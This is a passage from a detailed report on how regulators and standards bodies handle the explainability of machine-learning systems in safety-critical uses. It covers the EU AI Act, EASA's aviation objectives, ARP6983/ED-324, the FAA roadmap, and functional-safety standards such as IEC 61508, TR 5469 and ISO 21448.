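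Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind that figure and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

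Neither article requires an attribution or any other post-hoc explanation, or gives a measure of whether an explanation is good enough. Under the current wording, a provider could argue that a clear display, a confidence score and operator training are sufficient, and a regulator could equally answer that operators who see only "fault, 94%" can't interpret the output correctly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it exempts critical infrastructure such as electricity supply.

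Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires the European Commission to work with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics".

The call could cover explainability only through that last phrase, and the more natural reading is that Article 15 concerns the system's predictions. A broader reading is possible because the phrase is open-ended and explanations can affect how well people and the system perform together. TS 6254 also counts information that explains a decision as part of a system's output, so an attribution on an operator's screen would be an output whose accuracy someone could measure. But the AI Act does not adopt that definition, and it deals with the interpretation of outputs in Articles 13 and 14,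 which contain no similar call for benchmarks. Even on the broader reading, the Commission would only have to encourage such work, and manufacturers would have no new duty to measure their explanations.

### Harmonised standards and the Act's new dates

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission lists the subjects on which it has requested harmonised standards for the Act, including risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A similar list from the Commission's Joint Research Centre adds technical documentation. Neither list includes explainability separately, so it would most naturally come under transparency or human oversight.

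The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission made the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed both.

The late standards were one reason for changing the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems come later:

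| High-risk systems | Date on which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or performance don't count. A monitor meant to stop a machine before a failing bearing injures someone would meet the definition, but one that only schedules maintenance more cheaply probably wouldn't. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements for a particular kind of product if the law for that product already gives equivalent protection.

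As of October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act was available, EN 18286. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a provider controls development, documentation and changes. It changes little for explainability, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". It mainly supports Article 17, on quality management systems, and a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with Articles 13 to 15. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

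The drafts closest to explainability are in a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. Part 1, on logging, went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to its abstract, part 2, on transparency, will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN describes part 3, on human oversight, in the same terms and lists a draft from September 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). These parts may well require providers to give users explanations in some cases, but they are unlikely to set a numerical threshold because they have to cover uses as different as hiring software and power grids.

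### How committees reach agreement

National standards bodies send experts to the committees, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result. A working group writes a draft and revises it in response to the national bodies' comments, often several times, before a vote. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, not that everyone agrees. A full ISO standard needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A technical specification needs only two thirds within the committee, which makes it suitable for a subject such as explainability, where the methods are still changing. ISO reviews technical specifications after three years, so TS 6254 should come up for review in 2028.

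European harmonised standards go through extra steps. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that it reviews each finished standard and cites it in the Official Journal only if the assessment is positive. The public can comment on draft standards, and JTC 21, in a presentation published by the Council of the EU, asked national bodies to ensure their comments reflect a national consensus. Projects are confidential until the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in November 2026.

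JTC 21 has not always been able or willing to reuse international work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. Writing separate documents takes time, and the first request for AI standards allowed less than two years. A European standard takes six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

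### Why vocabulary and process come before measurement

Committees usually begin with vocabulary because later documents depend on it. TS 6254 and ETSI's specification both take their definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989, an earlier standard on terms and concepts. The JTC 21 publications listed on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, include technical reports on conformity assessment, data quality and environmental sustainability, and standards on quality management and the skills of AI ethicists. None of the titles listed there refers to measuring explanations.

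Process requirements are also easier to agree on than formulas. Any company can document its data sources without changing its product, but the choice of a measure can decide whose product looks best. For example, a company whose monitors use layer-wise relevance propagation would have reason to prefer sufficiency to pixel flipping, because the method ranked much higher on sufficiency in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues. A competitor could argue for pixel flipping on equally good evidence.

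A general standard also has to serve very different readers. The examples in TS 6254 include a judge deciding whether to trust a bail-risk score and a doctor considering whether to overrule a diagnosis. Trenta adds that measures of data quality are easier to write than measures of software quality, because data quality measures depend mostly on the data values, while software quality measures depend on many features of the context. Explanations depend on context even more, because an explanation's usefulness varies with the reader's knowledge and purpose.

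Standards committees are willing to publish formulas once a field has settled on them. In 2022, SC 42 issued ISO/IEC TS 4213, which sets out measures of classification performance, such as precision and recall, that researchers had used for decades. Institutional caution therefore explains only part of the delay in standardizing measures of explanations. SC 42 could publish the formula for the deletion metric now, but it has no agreed reference input for the formula and no trial data showing how much two laboratories' results should differ.

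### What measurement institutes can contribute

National measurement institutes are better placed than committees to produce such data. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the UK's primary measurement standards and, with its counterparts abroad, the international system of units. NIST has a similar role in the United States. These institutes characterise reference materials, compare laboratories and work out how uncertain a result is.

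NPL has started to apply this approach to AI. In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) see no clear consensus on how to measure explainability, and consider the person who receives an explanation the main judge of its quality. They describe three levels of evaluation from earlier research. In the most realistic, an expert tests the explanation on a real task, such as a radiologist using software that marks fractures. A cheaper test gives non-experts a simpler task, such as choosing the best of several explanations. The cheapest involves no people and uses a proxy measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, with a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose.

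A proxy such as the length of a rule or the depth of a decision tree is easy to measure, but it is only as good as the earlier evidence linking it to understanding. Neither of these proxies measures whether the reader recognises the quantities in the rule or tree.

Levene and colleagues also insist that a measurement, such as a deletion area of 0.33, is incomplete without its uncertainty. The invented interlaboratory trial gave a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.15. Doubling that, the usual convention for a confidence level of about 95%, gives an interval of 0.33 ± 0.30, or 0.03 to 0.63. Under the first team's settings, that interval includes the score of every possible ranking of cement, age and plasticiser except the worst.

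## How aviation regulators turn explainability into requirements

Aviation is the most complete worked example for mechanical systems because its regulators had most of the framework in place before machine learning arrived. They already graded software by how much harm a failure could cause, set human-factors rules for flight decks and required large aircraft to carry crash-protected recorders. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, built on all of these in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper contains 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, each describing something that the applicant (the company seeking approval) should do or show.

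The concept paper isn't law. Its objectives use the word "should", and EASA says they are not yet definitive guidance. But the agency can apply them to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an issue the existing rules don't settle. A company seeking approval for a trained model therefore has good reason to follow them now.

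### Learning assurance

EASA wants developers to show that a model works before they explain it. It calls the planned, systematic work this takes "learning assurance." Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, handles disturbances and performs well on data it has not seen.

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests at each stage. For trained models, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, which adds a second V for data and learning. The developer starts from the system's requirements and builds separate data sets for training, validation and testing. The developer then chooses an error measure and candidate types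 of model, trains and compares them, and evaluates the chosen model on the test set, including where it fails.

In the other half of the W, the developer moves that model to the computer that will run it in service, then checks its speed, its memory use and whether it still performs as well as it did in the laboratory. For the helicopter weight estimator, the rule that the airborne version must match the trained model bit for bit applies at this stage. An independent check then confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data correctly, and ordinary system tests complete the process.

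EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, but accepts that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inside of a complex model such as a neural network. Cima and colleagues surveyed explanation methods partly to see which gaps in learning assurance they could fill. A poor explanation doesn't automatically rule a product out. If neither learning assurance nor explanation methods reveal enough about the model, EASA expects the applicant to deal with the remaining risk in other ways, perhaps with a conventional system that checks the model's output.

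EASA also limits where companies may use trained models. Airborne software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would at first accept supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, only at level C or below. For unsupervised models, which look for patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. It cited a lack of operating experience and of accepted methods for meeting the most demanding objectives.

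### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA divides explainability into two kinds, according to who needs the explanation. Development and post-operations explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Operational explainability serves people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations however autonomous the system is, with the depth depending mainly on how serious a failure would be.

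Under EXP-01 and EXP-02, the applicant lists these readers and works out what each needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant should then identify and document methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole or for single outputs.

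EASA takes its examples of explanation methods from the CoDANN II project. They include pictures of what a network's filters respond to, inputs that most strongly activate part of the network, local approximations such as LIME, and saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image. The agency calls the list illustrative because it applies mainly to networks that process images. A team working on a vibration monitor or a weight estimator has to choose its own methods.

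EXP-03 does not require applicants to test the chosen method. An applicant could name SHAP, document the reference input and argue that it had met the objective, even if the attributions misdescribed the model. Showing that a model has no unintended behaviour is harder still. Faithful attributions for 200 bearing recordings might reveal that a network relies on a 50 Hz mains hum, but finding no such problem in those recordings would not prove that the network behaves sensibly on others.

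Engineers can check attributions better for surrogate models, which replace slow physical simulations, because the original simulation still exists. They can vary one input in both models and compare the effects. If an attribution shows that the surrogate relies on something the simulation ignores, they can confirm the error directly. EASA's two extra objectives for surrogates are to record the accuracy of the original simulation and to deal with the added uncertainty.

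The explanation software may itself need approval. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that AI-based tools need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. It also proposes that if a safety-related activity relies on unverified outputs, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning fits an ordinary SHAP package well, although the package is not an AI system. An engineer who uses attributions only to find suspicious records, then confirms each problem by running the model, relies on the package much less than one who submits the attributions as proof.

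EASA expects developers to apply EXP-03 again if they reuse a model on another aircraft, give it a new application or change the development environment. This is sensible, since retraining can change what a model relies on.

### Confidence, monitoring and recording

The other six objectives for this group, EXP-04 to EXP-09, don't require an attribution. They concern how far to rely on an output and how to reconstruct events later. They are easier to turn into pass-or-fail tests.

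EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. Suppose the weight estimator gives a range for each flight with 90% confidence. On 1,000 independent test flights, the true weight should fall inside the range about 900 times. If the 90% figure is correct, the count would usually be between 881 and 919, so 820 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But a correct confidence figure doesn't show what the model relies on. A bearing monitor that responds to the mains hum could pass the same test if every test recording had the hum in the same place.

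EXP-05 covers monitoring of the operational design domain. The system should check both the range and the distribution of its inputs, so that it also catches odd combinations of normal values. Take two readings that usually rise and fall together, such as engine torque and fuel flow. If z₁ and z₂ are their distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ is their correlation, a common measure of how unusual the pair is, called the Mahalanobis distance, is

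$$d=\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If torque and fuel flow have a correlation of 0.9 and both readings are 2 standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is 2.1. If torque is 2 standard deviations above average and fuel flow is 2 below, the distance is 8.9, which might indicate a failed sensor. A range check on each reading separately would accept both pairs.

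EASA doesn't prescribe this measure or any other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting such objectives. The choice matters because Mahalanobis distance suits data that form one cluster, whereas data from hovering and cruising helicopters may form two, with an average between them that matches no actual flight.

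EXP-06 and EXP-07 extend the monitoring to the model's outputs and its confidence, and EXP-08 adds the results to the recorded data. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interaction with the user. EASA expects recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself, and to continue while the system operates.

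Airlines can use the records to monitor safety in daily operation, and manufacturers can use them to look for drift, such as a gradual change in the inputs since development. Neither use needs a crash-protected recorder, but accident investigators need one on board, with memory that keeps its data for long periods without power. They also need tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse. They should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where communication between the system and its user broke down.

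If the model's parameters are frozen, a complete record of inputs is more useful than a stored attribution. Investigators can rerun the same version, confirm that it reproduces the recorded output, and compute several explanations with different reference inputs. They can also change one reading and see what the model would have done.

### When pilots and controllers need an explanation

For users, the need depends on how much authority the system has. EASA divides systems into the levels below.

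| AI level | What the system does | EASA's example | Explanation during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B | Helps the user choose, while the user decides and acts | Suggested diversion airport | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | Performs agreed tasks under the user's oversight | Automatic configuration for the approach | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what it has done |
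| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and can renegotiate tasks | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and argue about a course of action |
| 3A | Acts alone unless the user overrides it | One person managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Acts alone without a user | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The helicopter weight estimator would probably be level 1A if it only displayed a weight for the pilot to compare with the flight manual. It would then need no special explanation in the cockpit, though its engineers would still have to meet the development objectives.

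This division has a weakness. A traffic display at level 1A leaves every decision to the pilot, but a pilot can't avoid an aircraft that the display fails to show. That omission could do more harm than a bad suggestion at level 1B, which comes with an explanation. EASA addresses this risk through the assurance level and the monitoring objectives instead.

### Five attributes of an operational explanation

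EASA says explainability has to be put into practical terms before anyone can measure or assess it, and proposes five attributes for doing so. The objectives behind these attributes contain no thresholds. The table's third column gives measures an applicant could propose, and the last column shows what would still require judgement.

| Attribute | What the applicant should provide | What a tester could measure | What is left to judgement |
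|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous explanation | Share of users who read it correctly in a simulator | How many misreadings are acceptable |
| Relevance | Information that lets the user assess the decision | How often users accept bad advice and reject good advice | What to include |
| Level of abstraction | Detail suited to the task, situation and user | Number of items and reading time | The balance between detail and mental effort |
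| Timeliness | An explanation when the user needs it | Seconds between the explanation and the action | Which actions need one in advance |
| Validity | A valid explanation | Faithfulness and known-answer tests | What "valid" means, and the pass mark |

Timeliness is the easiest to measure. For example, EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the undercarriage, which changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Users should be able to ask for more detail. EASA also counts training as a kind of explanation, because a pilot who has learnt how the system works can often interpret its behaviour without a message on the screen.

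A relevant explanation might give the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight of each factor, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of its data. In a two-pilot cockpit, for example, both pilots need to know that they are looking at the same weather source. A designer can't show all of this in the few seconds a busy crew may have, so someone has to choose what to include.

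EASA lets the level of detail in an explanation depend partly on how much the user trusts the system, so a user who trusts it may accept a shorter explanation than one who doubts it. This may suit users' preferences, but it could leave people who trust the system too much with the least information for noticing its mistakes. This is a practical concern because over-reliance has grown with repeated use in experiments.

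Validity is the attribute closest to faithfulness, and the one with the least guidance. EASA states in a single sentence, EXP-17, that the applicant should ensure the validity of each specified explanation. It provides no accompanying definition or anticipated means of compliance, although it describes in some detail how to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing.

A "valid" explanation could be one that correctly describes the model or one that is true of the outside world. EASA's general definition of explainability supports the first reading, because it refers to information on how an application "produces its results". Under that reading, a justification that the model did not use would be invalid, although ISO/IEC TS 6254 allows such justifications.

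A hypothetical diversion assistant shows why the other four attributes can't make up for this one. The assistant recommends airport B and displays "Crosswind at A above limit". The message is clear, short, relevant and on time. But the model may have learnt from past flights that the airline usually diverts to B, where it has a maintenance base, and hardly use the wind.

A tester can take recorded situations in which the screen showed wind as the reason for the recommendation, set the crosswind at airport A to zero, and count how often the recommendation changes. If it changes in 190 of 200 cases, the explanation is usually right about what determined the recommendation. If it changes in only 12, the explanation is probably wrong, though the tester should first check for situations where airport A was unsuitable for another reason, such as a closed runway. A company could propose such a test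 with a pass mark of, for example, 95%, and EASA would have to judge whether that was enough.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a product designed to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says the software should make its reasoning traceable to the crew while the pilot remains the decision-maker. This seems to fit level 1B of EASA's scheme, under which the system's account of its reasoning would have to be valid as well as traceable.

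The remaining objectives deal with warnings. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for when the monitoring detects unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. Under EXP-19, users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. For the weight estimator, the procedure could be to ignore the estimate and calculate the weight from the fuel, passengers and cargo.

### From the concept paper to regulation

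On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal for rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers data-driven systems at levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The proposal keeps the main features of Issue 02. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes operational explainability as a key element that helps users understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Requirements still depend on the system's authority and the consequences of failure, and EASA again limits how critical the first systems may be. EASA doesn't permit models to keep learning in service, so any explanation submitted for approval describes a fixed model. A manufacturer can retrain a model on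 the ground but must introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

The biggest change is legal. A second proposal will connect the detailed specifications, which are general, to the regulations for particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others, along with all related certification specifications. Until that connection exists, the objectives have no firm place in the rules under which companies get their approvals.

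The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has asked for stricter limits. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and it told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. If understanding means reading the model directly, that condition would exclude most neural networks at every assurance level. EASA's approach would allow some of them at level C and below, with learning assurance, monitoring and other protections making up for what explanations can't provide. The association's condition is easier to apply but would exclude systems that might improve safety, while EASA's approach depends heavily on protections with little service history.

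The consultation on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. Ryan reports that by 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

Meanwhile, EASA continued to extend the concept paper. Proposed Issue 03, from 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules). Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still listed the document as a proposal on 5 December.

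*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that the issue keeps the division between operational and development explainability and adds a new idea called net safety benefit. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one grade lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 ruled out any reduction for the parts that make up a trained model and its data processing. If the new idea is kept, some models could reach the market with less rigorous evidence than their possible failures would normally require, so the proof of benefit would have to be strong.

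The five attributes are also hard to apply at level 3B, where nobody is present to judge whether an explanation is clear, relevant or timely. The post describes a separate automatic system that would take over the human's monitoring role. Validity would still matter to investigators, and it is the attribute that most needs a method of measurement.

### The industry standard and its performance thresholds

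SAE International, a US-based engineering association, and EUROCAE are jointly developing ARP6983 / ED-324, which is to be aviation's detailed industry standard for machine learning. The August 2025 version (summarised in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. It covers only supervised models that don't change in service, at airborne assurance level C or below.

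The draft standard and EASA both set the limit for aircraft at Level C, but their limits for air traffic equipment differ. Some of that equipment's software is graded from SWAL 1, the strictest, to SWAL 4. The draft standard covers software up to SWAL 2, whereas EASA said in Issue 02 that it would initially accept nothing stricter than SWAL 3. A developer could therefore follow the draft in full and still have a SWAL 2 system that EASA would not initially accept.

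The committee began with an explainability problem, since people can't directly understand a trained model's design or trace it to requirements. Its draft standard addresses this mainly through process and performance. The committee writes that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and its summary of how the standard addresses safety mentions requirements, data quality and limits on learning, but no explanation methods. The standard's scope excludes human factors, and therefore explanations for pilots and controllers.

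Thresholds are attractive because assessors can apply them consistently. An assessor can check whether the weight estimator's average error is below 3%, and two laboratories with the same model and test set should get the same answer. A model that misses the threshold fails even if its attribution map is persuasive.

But a threshold covers only the conditions in the test data, and low error rates take a great deal of testing. If a model makes no errors in n independent hours of representative operation, then to be 95% confident that its error rate is below p per hour, the tester needs

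$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for a major failure (level C) is one per 100,000 flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without an error. For a catastrophic failure (level A), the limit is one per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours to show. Other equipment can catch a model's errors, so the model needn't reach these rates by itself. Even so, nobody should expect performance tests alone to be enough for a trained model at level A, because they would take too long.

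Explanations can help testers judge whether a test set is representative. If all the test recordings contain the same mains hum, 300,000 hours of testing will not reveal that the model depends on it, but a few faithful attributions might. The attributions would not lower the measured error rate, but the tester could use them to identify which conditions are missing from the test set.

ED-324 has missed its target date of June 2026. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee had planned a second for March 2026. In its June 2026 annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. According to the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, it was still a draft in late October, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on human factors has the same target, and one on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.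 The human-factors report assesses concerns, so it is unlikely to give designers a test for EXP-17.

### The FAA's roadmap

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, four months after EASA's Issue 02. The roadmap is a strategy that sets out principles and planned work but no requirements for particular products. Its principles include working within the existing aviation system, introducing AI step by step and using industry consensus standards. The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change.

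The roadmap does not include explainability among its guiding principles, and it has no counterpart to EASA's 19 objectives or five attributes. One of its principles, that people should treat AI as a tool and avoid personifying it so that responsibility stays with humans, might still affect how designers write explanations. EASA shares some of the FAA's caution and speaks of a system's "situation representation" instead of its awareness. But it also expects AI systems to become teammates, and at level 2B it wants them to negotiate and argue with the user. A cockpit display that argues for a recommendation would be harder to reconcile with the FAA's principle than one that lists the wind, the runway length and the remaining fuel.

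The FAA prefers consensus standards, so ARP6983 is a natural candidate for a means of compliance in the United States. The committee presented the draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. If the FAA accepted the standard without additions, a company could seek approval for a level C diversion assistant with evidence about its data, development and performance. US rules on flight-deck design would still apply to the display. In Europe, the company would also have to address EASA's objectives on explanations, including the one on validity, which nobody has yet said how to meet.

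## Machinery and road vehicles

A mechanical press can close faster than an operator can pull a hand away, so press makers fit devices that stop the stroke when someone reaches in. Many presses use a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stops the press when anything interrupts it. A camera with a trained model could stop the press for hands but not for sheet metal, reducing needless stops. The camera system's maker would have to satisfy the rules for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

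### Functional safety under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure. Engineers identify situations that could injure someone and assess how dangerous each one is. They then limit the probability of random faults and, for the more dangerous situations, use additional methods to avoid systematic errors. An independent body can certify the result.

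The assessment produces a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 62061, which applies the same approach to machinery, uses a points system. For the press, losing fingers has a severity of 3 out of 4. Reaching in at least once an hour scores 5 points, a likely hazardous event scores 4, and an unavoidable injury scores 5. At that severity, the total of 14 points gives SIL 3.

Unlike aircraft assurance levels, which grade the rigour of development, each SIL also has a numerical target. For functions in frequent use, SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and SIL 2 allows ten times as many. The target applies to random hardware failures, such as a camera chip burning out. Engineers calculate the system's expected failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, and use duplicate channels and self-tests to meet the target.

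Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 handles its errors differently from hardware failures. IEC 61508-3 lists development techniques, such as coding rules, design reviews and test coverage, and grades each one as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition grades AI that corrects faults as not recommended at SIL 2 or above. That entry doesn't cover trained models that detect hands.

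### Where a trained model does not fit

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, known as TR 5469, on this problem. As a technical report, it provides information and sets no requirements. One of its annexes considers which entries in the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 work for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

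Many of the software techniques in IEC 61508-3 still apply to machine learning, at least for the software around the model. Engineers can review the libraries that multiply matrices like any other code. The model itself is harder to check, because the standard calls for tests that exercise every statement and branch. A neural network usually has few branches, so one photograph may run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it treats other photographs. TR 5469 suggests redefining complexity for networks by their nodes, layers and connections, and describes formal proof of a whole AI application as hardly possible.

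Specifying the task is also difficult. "Detect every hand" leaves open whether the system must recognise a hand in a thick glove, two fingertips behind a metal sheet, or a hand holding tongs. TR 5469 raises the same issue with pedestrians, using the example of a person in a wheelchair. As a partial remedy, it describes existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which require a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. Testers can measure this regardless of the technology the sensor uses.

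The failure-rate target is the requirement that fits a machine-learning model worst. A missed hand is a systematic failure, because a frozen model will always miss the same hand in the same image, but it looks random to the operator because nobody knows which images will cause a miss. If a hand enters during the closing stroke once an hour and the model misses one hand in 10,000, there will be one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours on average, which is a thousand times the SIL 3 limit for hardware. Meeting that limit would require a rate of no more than one miss in 10 million. Under the rule used for aircraft, demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent hand entries without a miss. Consecutive video frames of one hand would not count as independent entries.

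### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 sorts AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure it. The table lists the roles, which TR 5469 calls usage levels, with invented examples for a press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | A network detects a hand and stops the press |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports a dirty camera lens |
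| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool generates a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the press early, so that the light curtain has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network counts finished parts |

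The other part of the classification is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can fill the gap with additional methods, such as tests on carefully designed data or a separate monitor. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. One product can contain several classes, for example Class I libraries running a Class II network. At every usage level except D, the classification assumes that the model learns only during development.

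Explainability can affect a model's class, although it isn't a third axis. TR 5469 lists it among the factors relevant to classification and states that engineers could in theory treat a model as Class I if its behaviour became completely explainable to people. This might happen with a small formula whose parameters an engineer can check. Engineers could also learn from a network how to solve the problem and then write ordinary software that does the same.

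A heatmap of one image is far from a complete explanation. TR 5469 accepts that heatmaps help developers understand decisions, especially unexpected ones. But it warns that an explanation taken from a network's middle layers can't on its own justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers could invalidate it. It adds that a clear and coherent explanation can be inaccurate. For models that nobody can fully explain, it describes a documented evaluation of interpretability in relation to risk, but gives no formula or pass mark.

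The closest example to the press is a warehouse robot that stops when something enters its path. A network turns camera images into a map of distances, and conventional software checks the map for obstacles. The network is at level A1 and in Class II. Interpretability is among the properties to address, but the detailed example covers only verifiability, with performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. The list of properties for the robot includes transparency, but the table that assigns properties to development stages lists explainability instead. An assessor would need the maker to clarify which one it had evaluated.

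### The successor series, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, including some on the properties of AI systems, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project that began in February 2025. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. BSI describes the series as joint work by the IEC subcommittee for functional safety and SC 42, the AI committee that produced TS 6254.

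ISO/IEC's series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is still in draft, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Part 1 could require some Class II systems to be evaluated for explainability, but like the general standards, it covers too many uses for a single minimum score to suit them all.

### Interpretability as a pass/fail criterion in ISO 21448

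ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A driver-assistance system can fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun without any such malfunction. ISO 21448, titled "Safety of the intended functionality", covers such dangers. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known ones, and estimate the risk from those they haven't found.

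Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions are based on relevant data and not on artefacts. Manufacturers can use the analysis as a pass/fail criterion when they validate or test a model. This is the most direct way to set a threshold for explanations in any of the vehicle or machinery standards.

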